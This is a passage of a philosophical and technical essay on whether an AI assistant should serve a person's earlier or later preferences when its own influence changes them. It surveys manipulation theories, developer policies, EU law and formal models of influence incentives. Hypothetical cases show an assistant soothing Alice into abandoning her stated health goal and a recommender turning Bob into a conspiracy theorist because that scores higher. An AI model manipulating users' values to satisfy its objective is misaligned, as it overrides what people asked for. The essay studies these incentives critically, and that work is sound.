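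This concern applies to AI journaling tools, which people already use to think about themselves. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Reflective Agency*, warn that such tools may shape how people understand themselves as well as support them. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, report that goals written by an AI undermined the motivation they were supposed to drive. A well-worded statement of what Alice wants, written by an AI, may help her less than a clumsy one she has worked out herself.

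An AI tool can be less intrusive if it supplies facts and leaves the conclusion to the user. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied people who ask chatbots subjective questions about their own lives, and gave its 52 participants a report on how they had been using AI. Many were surprised by the report and planned to rely on AI less for such questions, while 7 wanted to use AI more and 6 did not intend to change. These were intentions rather than later behaviour. The report also had to select its facts, but participants could at least compare them with what they remembered doing.

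Designers can also ask people directly about their long-term aims. In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from psychological research that separates the long-term preferences people express from immediate desires they often regret. They ran two studies with a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. In the first, they asked users how they would ideally like to use AI and where it had made them more capable. Users mainly valued practical help, such as completing tasks, finding information and learning. Social and emotional benefits were less common and mattered less to them.

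The second study measured how much control users felt they had over their experience with AI. Those who felt more able to shape a model's outputs felt more in control and also reported larger gains in what they could do. Iyer and colleagues conclude that AI products should treat users' agency as a primary design principle. But the gains are self-reported, and their link to control doesn't show that giving people more control would make them more capable, because skilled users might both steer a model better and get more out of it.

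The first study gives Alice's assistant a reason to ask her before taking on the role of providing emotional comfort. It doesn't show what Alice herself would want on reflection. The participants lacked full information and described their aspirations with the knowledge and outlook they had that day.

People can also misjudge why they choose as they do. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 participants made 750 choices between situations in which an AI might offer to help them write. They said urgency mattered most, but urgency didn't predict their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems built on what people said predicted their choices with 57.7 per cent accuracy, and systems built on their behaviour with 61.3 per cent. The difference is small, and the better predictor of a choice isn't necessarily the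 better guide to what someone would endorse. Alice's past orders predict her next burger very well, but they don't show whether she would endorse ordering it.

Increasingly, an AI asks people what they want. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 users of the company's Claude models, in 159 countries, about their hopes and concerns. Follow-up questions can lead people whether a human or an AI asks them. But an assistant that asks Alice about her aspirations, and is then scored on meeting them, also has an incentive to influence her answers. It would be safer for her to write her aspirations down, or talk them through with a friend, before the assistant starts work.

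## Judging the change by how it came about

An assistant that picks Alice's reading can steer her considered judgement as easily as her cravings, so it makes sense to judge the change by how the assistant brought it about. On this view, nobody has to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice is wiser. The later Alice has full authority if her preferences changed in a legitimate way, but otherwise her approval can't justify the change.

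People already judge governments by how they came to power. A party that wins a fair election is entitled to office and a usurper is not, even if the usurper would govern better. If we judge changes of preference the same way, recovered addicts, converts and most parents keep their authority, but a government that blackmailed someone into adopting a child can't cite that parent's gratitude in its defense. And if Alice had read about nutrition, decided she had been too anxious and started ordering burgers, her assistant should simply place the order, even though she might end up exactly like the soothed Alice.

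This seems to stop an influencer from choosing its own judge, because making someone grateful doesn't change the methods it used. But the view needs an account of which methods are legitimate.

### Ammann's argument

Nora Ammann argued for applying this idea to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* and in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Her argument has three premises.

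The first is that human values are malleable. People's values change as they age, and are often unsettled to begin with. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which making a choice changed what people wanted, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Ammann adds Paul's transformative experiences and what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, working towards a value one doesn't yet have. A critic could say, like Stigler and Becker, that our deepest values stay fixed and only our means change. But few people could list their deepest values, so an AI would still have to deal with the values that change.

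The second premise is that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. Ammann's examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

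All three end up with the same harmless taste, so the taste can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling. Ammann explains it in terms of self-determination, which depends on how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped listening at any time, while the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley falls in between, since they could close the app but never set out to change, and the company chose the videos partly for its own profit.

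The third premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will become more able to as they improve. Together, the premises imply that designers must avoid two opposite mistakes. One is building an AI that changes people's values illegitimately. Russell warns, for example, about feeds that make their users more predictable.

The other mistake is to block legitimate change. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse". Our values direct our attention, and a precise measure of a value narrows that attention. A student who judges her education by her grades may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, which grades don't capture, and so may never find out how much she cares about them. AI could make this worse. A person reading job applications sometimes sees an odd candidate and realises that the firm needs something nobody had written down. A program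 that scores applications against the written criteria will pass over that candidate, and the firm won't discover the need. Likewise, an assistant that knew Daniel had slept through a concert would probably have recommended something other than jazz.

Ammann counts this as a wrong to Daniel as well as a missed opportunity. We would call a society authoritarian if it kept people from pursuing new values. People also need to be able to change their minds, because they have often been mistaken about what matters.

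The self-determination criterion is hard to apply to Ulysses contracts, in which people bind themselves in advance. A man entering a detox clinic who asks the staff not to let him leave can't redirect the process once it starts, but it still seems legitimate because he chose it beforehand. The criterion also rules out some changes for the better. Ammann accepts that it would normally forbid pressing a button that turned everyone against war, but thinks that giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse. Ammann calls the account preliminary and says it still needs testing on cases such as parenting and education.

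### Two philosophers with the same values

Philosophers were already arguing about whether a person's history matters in this way. In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has concluded, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he secretly hires brainwashers to erase her competing values and give her Ann's. Afterward, Beth is as devoted to philosophy as Ann and endorses her new values when she examines them.

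Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both women, because each wants to have the desires she has. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous in her devotion, since the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. Frankfurt held that how a person came to have a desire doesn't matter if she wholeheartedly endorses it. After all, Ann may owe her devotion to a strict father, and nobody chooses all the causes of their character. But Ann could weigh what her father taught her against everything else she cared about, whereas the dean removed the values Beth would have used to object.

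A theory that relies on history also has to account for people who have none. A woman with Ann's values who popped into existence a minute ago, fully grown, would not have formed those values by reflecting on them, but it seems odd to say that she can't act autonomously. Mele answers that autonomy requires only the absence of the wrong sort of past.

John Christman gave a fuller account in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she meets three conditions:

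- She did not resist the way the desire developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth's change fails the first condition, since she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them. Alice's is harder to classify. She would have objected in January if she had watched her assistant start to soothe her, but by April she might have watched it continue and approved. The second condition would discount that approval if being soothed had made her less able to reflect, but people can often think more clearly when they are relaxed than when they are frightened.

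So Christman's test gives different answers depending on whether the earlier or the later Alice is watching. His later book, *The Politics of Persons* (2009), asks whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. This leaves the judgment to the later self, and the contented Alice might learn how she was changed and not mind. A historical account can avoid this problem by letting the earlier self judge the method. This version seems better, because the earlier self is the one whose consent was missing.

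The later self keeps some authority even after an illegitimate change. Like the contented Alice, Beth has a strong claim not to be changed back against her will. But she loses the power to vouch for the dean, though she may regain some of it if she tests her new values over several years and finds her own reasons for keeping them.

### What counts as manipulation

When people call a method illegitimate, they often mean that it is manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. This disagreement matters in practice because some laws already forbid manipulative AI.

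On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. This fits the dean's brainwashers and subliminal advertising, but many manipulators depend on their victim's reasoning. In *Othello*, Iago plants Desdemona's handkerchief and lets Othello infer that she is unfaithful.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. That covers Iago and an advertiser who secretly works out when a customer feels lonely. It doesn't cover a father who gets his children to visit by sighing that he will have to spend Christmas alone, because they know exactly what he is doing.

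Robert Noggle defines manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers mistaken or inappropriate. This definition covers Iago, and it covers the sighing father if he knows that his children have no reason to feel guilty. But a demagogue who shares the fears he spreads is not a manipulator by this definition. Neither is a recommendation algorithm, since it doesn't consider anything mistaken or inappropriate.

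Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence fits software better. On his view, a manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have. Alice's assistant fits this description. It soothed her because soothing scored well in training, and would have done so whether or not her worries were justified.

### Three hard cases

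These accounts disagree about cases that a designer would have to settle.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden | Trickery | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good teacher | Sometimes | Often | No | No |
| An honest persuader who nearly always wins | No | No | No | Possibly |
| A hypnotist whom a smoker hires | Yes | No | No | Arguably |

A good piano teacher makes a seven-year-old practise scales long before the child can see the point, and may use stickers to keep her going. Aristotle thought that moral education should shape desires by habit, and as Kanwal and Tran point out, many schools still try to instil values such as fairness and tolerance. If influence were always wrong when it bypassed or hid reasons, most of how we raise children would be illegitimate. The difference between teaching and indoctrination seems to lie partly in what the pupil can do afterwards. The piano teacher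 gives the child an ear for music, which she can later use to judge her teacher's taste or decide that she prefers the drums. A cult, by contrast, trains its members to distrust thoughts that might lead them to leave.

An honest persuader is a harder case. Suppose an AI says only true and relevant things, openly admits that it is trying to persuade, and could convince 95 of 100 school-leavers to become nurses or 95 of them to become electricians. At least 90 of them could then be convinced of either, so their choice of career would depend on which one the AI argued for. Each of them could give good reasons for the choice, and no single argument would be flawed.

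Nothing is wrong here according to the accounts based on bypassing, hiding and trickery. On Klenk's account, something is wrong if the AI chose its arguments for their effect. The answer is less clear if the test is self-determination, since the school-leavers can walk away but have little chance of a different result if they stay and listen. One remedy is for the AI to argue both sides equally well. That would help the 90 more than a ban on persuasion would, because they had heard only one side. It would not help much if the AI still controlled the order of the arguments, as the example of Alice's two books showed.

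In the third case, a smoker hires a hypnotist to take away her craving. The method bypasses her reasoning, and she wants it to, because she has already concluded that she should quit but has kept smoking. This looks like a clear example of legitimate change. Daniel's weeks of listening to jazz were similar, except that he did the work himself. But the smoker agreed only to lose a craving, so her permission doesn't cover the hypnotist also making her fonder of the clinic.

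An AI also has to work out whether the person asking is the one it will influence. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a case like this. A 41-year-old father of two daughters who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the assistant to change his view so that he can test his beliefs. OpenAI counts a refusal as a mistake. It also rejects a one-sided attack on Candidate X, because anyone could then get personalised propaganda by posing as the voter they wanted to sway. In the answer it approves, the assistant declines to tailor its persuasion and offers general arguments from the other side. That answer still groups its points around AI policy and being a parent, so it is somewhat tailored to him, which shows how hard it is to separate relevance from targeting.

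Permission can also fail when a change happens in small steps. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent more willing to commit murder. He might accept for the good he could do with the money. He is then slightly less horrified by the second pill, and less again by the third. He consents to each pill, but before the first one he would never have agreed to take a hundred.

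### Limiting how much an AI may change someone

Gandhi would have been safer with a limit on the total change. Kanwal and Tran propose such limits in *Constructive Alignment*. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Their AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over their whole interaction, subject to five constraints, called meta-preferences, on how it may affect the person.

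The one that would have helped Gandhi is bounded influence. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at time t, let π be the AI's policy (its way of acting), and let π₀ be a baseline policy for comparison. The baseline might be minimal intervention, though for a tutoring program it might be a human tutor. The AI's influence at time t is the distance d between the preferences we would expect, on average, under the two policies:

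Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

The AI must then satisfy two limits:

- Total influence: Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B
- Influence at each step: Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ for every t

Here T is the last step, B is a budget for the whole period, and δₘₐₓ is meant to limit how fast preferences change but doesn't do so as written. Suppose Alice's concern for her health would stay at 8 out of 10 under the baseline, and an AI lowers it to 5 within ten months.

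| How the AI changes her | Largest gap from baseline | Sum of monthly gaps | Largest drop in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once in month 1 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| By 0.3 each month | 3 | 16.5 | 0.3 |
| All at once in month 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The limit at each step applies to the first column of figures, which is the same for all three. The sum penalises changes more the longer they last, so the plan with the lowest penalty is to leave Alice alone for nine months and then transform her overnight. A limit on the speed of change would cap the last column.

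The formula also compares averages. If an AI were equally likely to raise Alice's concern for her health to 10 or lower it to 6, the average would stay at 8 and the AI's measured influence would be zero. Designers could fix this by measuring how far each possible outcome lies from the baseline before averaging. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch, and both problems look fixable.

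A deeper problem is that these limits depend only on how far a person moves, not on how she was moved. Daniel and Elsa moved equally far, so the limits treat them alike. Only one of the other four constraints concerns methods, and it covers only factual errors.

| Constraint | What it requires | How the soothed Alice fares |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between her layers of preference | Passes, because she no longer wants both burgers and health |
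| Reflective endorsement | Limited dissatisfaction when she looks back at the end | Passes, because she is content |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that shape her preferences | Passes if the assistant told her nothing false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping her options open when the AI is unsure what she wants | Unclear |

Judging a change by inner coherence can even favour soothing the person. In Kanwal and Tran's example, someone takes on more work to support their family and ends up neglecting them, and the remedy is to revise the goal so that it serves the deeper commitment to family again. But the formula only adds up the conflict over time, and an AI can reduce that conflict just as well by weakening the commitment.

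### Can the influencer still choose its judge?

Kanwal and Tran write the endorsement constraint as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the whole course of events, D is how dissatisfied the person is with it, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. The person judges by θ_T, her preferences at the end. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as the test for nudges, because an AI that can change θ_T can make D as small as it likes.

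The limits on influence partly prevent this. Suppose Alice would reject her new life as long as her concern for her health stayed above 4. If δₘₐₓ is 3, the AI can only bring her from 8 down to 5, where she still objects. If δₘₐₓ is 4, it can bring her to 4, and she approves. The AI can therefore still choose which future Alice judges the change, but only from those it can produce within the limit. Someone who started at 4.5 would need only a slight push, so the limit protects firm convictions better than the unsettled ones people often have when facing a big decision.

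Kanwal and Tran mention asking for endorsement over a period instead of only at the end, which would show whether Alice objects along the way. A stronger safeguard would be to also estimate how she would have judged events if she had developed under the baseline. But if she would have become addicted to something under the baseline, that version of her might reject the treatment that saved the actual Alice. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, and say that somebody must then decide which changes count as improvements. Limits on influence can't replace a judgement about an AI's methods, and work best as a backstop when the AI might be using bad methods without anyone noticing.

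### What developers tell their models

AI companies have had to write rules on influence while philosophers still disagree. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, tells Claude to influence people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

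They define manipulation as influence "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This is close to the first philosophical account, but because the definition includes the word "illegitimate", Claude still has to judge which means are legitimate. Their permission to use fitting emotions is closer to Noggle's account. Their definition of deception depends on consent, since it covers creating false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening.

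Askell and colleagues would also worry about the honest persuader. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. So they ask Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, though it may still state them and say when a claim is false. These rules cover only Claude's own statements. When a user wants help manipulating a third party, Claude is supposed to decide whether to help by weighing the possible harm.

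OpenAI's rules are more specific on politics. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and no developer or user can lift the ban. A persuasive speech for a general audience is allowed. The rule therefore depends on whether the content is targeted, which is easier to check than whether an argument bypasses reason, but it may also block an accurate letter written for the people it concerns most. Another section, "Don't have an agenda", covers persuasion more generally.

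Both companies also address reliance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. An August 2026 revision clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. These documents describe the companies' aims, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match their ideals.

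Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. As with other appeals to reflection, it matters when the person reflects, since Alice might well endorse her reliance after a year of daily comfort. But Askell and colleagues treat reliance differently if someone has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. Alice told her assistant at the start that she wanted to live more healthily and expected to waver. Under rules like these, the assistant should at least have reminded her of what she'd said before it started soothing her.

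## Putting welfare, rights or open options ahead of preferences

An AI might persuade people to want very little without ever lying to them or pressuring them. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If we judge a life by how well the person's preferences are satisfied, his is going well, and an AI that made its users more like him could nearly always satisfy their preferences.

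If an AI can manufacture a preference, that preference can't also limit what the AI may do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that comparing how well informed preferences are often doesn't settle which ones the AI should follow. When someone's preferences change because she has learned something, an AI can treat the new ones as improved versions of the old. But when her preferences drift, or she takes up a new way of life, the new ones may be no better informed than the old, and the choice between them has to rest on something other than preferences.

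### What is good for a person anyway

Objective accounts of welfare hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives a sample list that includes knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. The bad things it lists include being deceived and manipulated. Soothing Alice was bad for her by that list, even if she never minds, because it damaged her health and was manipulative. Most lists also include enjoyment, so her contentment is still a benefit, but it has to outweigh those harms for the soothing to have been good for her overall.

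The obvious objection is paternalism, since somebody has to write the list and Alice may disagree with it. Peter Railton argued that a thing can't be good for someone if it wouldn't appeal to her at all even when she was rational and fully aware of it. Elizabeth Barnes's complaint about judgements of deaf people's lives suggests that a list can also contain its author's prejudices.

One reply separates what is good for people from what anyone may impose on them. Martha Nussbaum lists central capabilities, such as health, play and planning one's own life, but wants governments to secure these capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. Someone with plenty of food can still choose to fast. An AI could likewise use welfare only to limit how it changes people. It would not soothe Alice into caring less about her health, and holding back would not override any choice of hers because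 she never asked to be soothed. If she asks for a burger, the AI can say what it thinks and then order one.

This rule deals with the grass-counter and the soothed Alice, but not with the woman considering adoption. A life as a parent and a life with evenings at the club are both good on any sensible list. An influencer could push her towards either without making her worse off, so we still need to know whose preferences count.

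### The norms of the job

The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed that an AI should do what it morally ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is too abstract to build, and suggest the narrower aim of following the norms that suit the AI's role. A food-delivery app should normally just take Alice's order, while an assistant she has asked to help her eat well should mention what she said before.

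Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When developers ask people to compare two chatbot answers, they usually ask which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which the rater would enjoy more, so the ratings are evidence about a standard. Matching preferences directly is still fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can easily trade price against quality.

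They suggest that a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it helps her make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. It also lets those values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating them or holding them in place. It would take Alice's first request seriously because the request expressed something she valued, but it would let her outgrow it.

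A role has the advantage that its standards come from outside the relationship, so an assistant can't lower them by changing Alice. Similarly, a doctor's duties don't lessen because a patient has grown fond of her. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards, and AI systems may influence those people too. For example, a generation that grew up with soothing assistants might regard soothing as good service.

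The ideal also depends on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable change, which it doesn't define. It can guide an assistant's behavior while a person's values are in dispute, and that may be enough most of the time. But it provides no general way to choose between Alice's two selves when they want incompatible things and the assistant must act for one of them.

### A right over one's own mind

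The law gives people a right to bodily integrity, which is one reason doctors need consent to operate. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) describe a similar right to mental integrity, which protects people from certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with their minds. Bublitz and Merkel had proposed a legal right to mental self-determination in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), covering manipulation and severe interference by the state or other people.

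In a book on the subject, Douglas gives two arguments for such a right. One is that it best explains why some ways of influencing people seem wrong. The other is that if we own ourselves, we own our minds, so others may not interfere with our minds as they please.

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno defined mental integrity more narrowly in 2017. On their account, a violation must directly manipulate a person's neural signals without consent and cause harm. They also proposed a right to psychological continuity, to protect people's identity from changes that brain stimulation might cause. Nita Farahany's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) defends "cognitive liberty", self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, which includes the freedom to alter one's mind and to refuse alteration.

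Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity would protect Alice from an unwanted electrode but not from her assistant, which only talked to her. A broader right could cover the assistant, but it would need a definition of which conversations violate it, and philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, advises lawyers to work out what existing human rights protect before adding new ones. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, already protects mental integrity.

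Alice has this right both before and after the change, so it settles who may authorise a change, but only while she can consent. It leaves open what the assistant should do about dinner and what doctors owe Margo, whose disease changed her without anyone interfering.

### What the law forbids in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

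- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These substantially impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, so it can cover a system that learned to manipulate people while training on their feedback. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

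In one of the European Commission's examples, which resembles Alice's case, a chatbot meant to support healthy living exploits users' vulnerabilities, and some take up unhealthy habits and suffer serious harm. The ban covers this chatbot. But it doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit, because the benefits to their health outweigh the temporary discomfort. A defender of mental integrity should find that troubling unless the smokers agreed to it. In effect, the ban combines a rule about methods with a test of welfare.

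The ban makes no general exception for consent, as Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Playing with the Brain* points out. The Act's *Recital 29* does exempt lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, such as the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives. Consent can also affect whether a technique is manipulative. For example, the Commission would allow a language course that openly uses subliminal techniques on learners who freely choose it.

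Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a newer ban, on AI-generated intimate images of identifiable people, applies only where the person hasn't given explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December. It is among the prohibitions added by amendments in force since July 2026, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* summarises.

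Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information obtained from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it. Girardi had used a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity. The court found that Emotiv had violated his privacy and his physical and psychic integrity by storing and commercialising his data, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights* reports that the court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to make sure the device complied with the law.

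The amendment doesn't specify whether consent makes an intervention lawful, and leaves the conditions to ordinary legislation. Girardi alleged that Emotiv didn't obtain informed consent, according to OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling* (2023), so the case gives little guidance on what valid consent would permit. The case also concerned a device that reads the brain, not one that changes what people want.

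UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025). Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* lists practices that UNESCO asks governments to prohibit, including marketing to people in their sleep, using neural data in recommender systems to manipulate people, and enhancement that undermines human dignity or identity. The recommendation makes free and informed consent a condition of using neurotechnology, but UNESCO asks governments to ban these practices rather than leave them to individual consent.

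In the workplace, UNESCO wants people to opt in beforehand and to be able to opt out at any time. This protects the worker wearing the device today, even if they were enthusiastic about it earlier. The rule would cover Alice's assistant only if the assistant used neural data, or other data that reveals mental states, such as her heart rate or eye movements.

### Judging by opportunities

Robert Sugden doubts that people have stable preferences beneath their mistakes, so he proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in having more options, whatever they turn out to want. He imagines a person who treats all her past and future choices as her own, even when they conflict. If such a person, Alice, ordered a salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday, nobody would have to decide which order reflected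 her true preferences.

An AI judged by Alice's options gains nothing by changing what she wants. Unfortunately, it loses nothing either.

| What the assistant does | Effect on her options | Result by this standard |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to order fast food | She has fewer | Worse |
| Soothes her until she never wants salad | None | No different |
| Offers a lock on fast food that she can use or ignore | She has one more | Better |

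The criterion fits awkwardly with Ulysses contracts because having a lock adds an option, but using it removes others. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), Sugden doubts that many people want to restrain themselves, but Sunstein points to the popularity of programmes to end addictions.

The criterion explains what was wrong with breaking the young clown's legs, since that closed off most other lives. But it can rank two sets of options only if one contains everything in the other. Adopting a child makes some lives possible and others impossible, so neither set contains the other.

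Counting the options would allow a comparison. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that we must rank sets by counting if we accept these mild-looking assumptions:

- All sets with only one option offer equal freedom.
- Having two options offers more freedom than having just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

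But if we measure freedom by counting options, a menu of three burgers offers more freedom than a menu of a burger and a salad. To avoid this, we have to decide which options are worth having, and that requires somebody's preferences or a list of what is good for people. Where the criterion does apply, it gives authority to whoever is choosing at the time, including Alice after the assistant has manufactured her wishes.

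### Changes that can be undone

If an AI can't tell whose preferences count, it can at least try not to make the answer permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when we expect to learn more later, avoiding an irreversible step has a value of its own. The European Commission also treats irreversible harm as more serious when deciding whether harm is significant.

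Suppose Alice values her life at 7 and is considering a drug that would calm her. By her present standards, it is equally likely to give her a life worth 9 or one worth 3. If the effect is permanent, taking the drug is worth 6 on average, so she should decline. If she can stop after a bad result and return to 7, trying it is worth 8 on average, so she should try it.

This assumes that she would stop if the result were bad. If the drug leaves her content even then, she may have only a one in four chance of stopping. Trying the drug is then worth 6.5, and she should decline after all. Being able to undo a change protects a person only if she would still want to undo it. The soothed Alice could have gone back to salad on any day, but she no longer wanted to.

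A better safeguard is for the change to end by itself. Alice could agree beforehand to stop the drug after three months and decide whether to continue once it has worn off, when she would know both ways of living. She has to agree in advance, because stopping the drug against her will would impose another change on a contented person. This safeguard works only for changes that wear off, so it would not help with becoming a parent or being convinced by an argument.

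Even after a successful trial, Alice might want to continue while she is on the drug and want to stop once she is off it. She would have tried the drug before forming either preference, so experience alone wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

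## Can any of these views be written as an objective for an AI?

An engineer training Alice's assistant can't put off choosing between two versions of Alice the way Alice herself can, because training requires a score for whatever the assistant does, and any score favors one version over the other. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model that makes this choice explicit and used it to compare eight ways of scoring an AI. They found that each one either gives the AI a reason to change people in objectionable ways or risks stopping it from doing much.

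### A person with several reward functions

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores each transition. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the highest average total reward over a set number of steps called the horizon.

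Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and moods). Each θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same move can score well by one θ and badly by another. The AI's action can also change θ. The model therefore gives a probability for each combination of next world and next person:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In an ordinary decision process, "earn the highest total" is a complete instruction. Here it isn't, because the total is

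R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ = ?) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ = ?) + …

and someone has to replace each question mark.

Carroll and colleagues prove that an engineer can turn any rule for scoring a whole course of events into an ordinary reward function, as long as the AI's description of the world includes everything that has happened so far. Any of the six positions can therefore become an objective once somebody makes it precise enough to score every possible course of events, but the proof doesn't help in choosing between them.

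In the model, a situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to hold. The inaction baseline is the way the person's reward function would develop if the AI did nothing at every step. An AI influences the person if its policy makes some course of development more or less likely than it would be under that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it influences the person.

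This last definition is deliberately broad. If an objective rewarded an AI only for acting at random, and its random actions happened to change people, the objective would count as creating an influence incentive even though the AI gains nothing from the changes. The definition also requires choosing a baseline. In a news feed example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

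### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob uses an AI system that can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy content. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Carroll and colleagues give each version of Bob a score for each action.

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
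| Score by Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Score by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy content even if he comes to enjoy it, and the conspiracy theorist Bob wants to see it even if he stops believing it. The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy for the original Bob is never to show him this content, while the best policy for the conspiracy theorist is always to show it.

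Suppose the AI plans three steps ahead and scores each step by the preferences Bob has when the step begins. The original Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, so the second and third videos score 100 each and the total is 100. Leaving him alone scores 10 per step, or 30 in total, so the AI should show him the videos. If it plans only two steps ahead, it should not, because the videos would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20. The first video scores 110 less than leaving Bob alone and each later one scores 90 more, so showing the videos scores higher only when at least two steps follow the first.

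Here is how Bob fares under all eight objectives, again over three steps. The matches with the philosophical positions are approximate.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Closest position | Best plan for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at that step | A share for every self | Show conspiracies (100 against 30) |
| Final | Bob's at the end | The later self | Show conspiracies (300 against 30) |
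| Initial | Bob's at the start | The earlier self | Leave him alone (30 against −300) |
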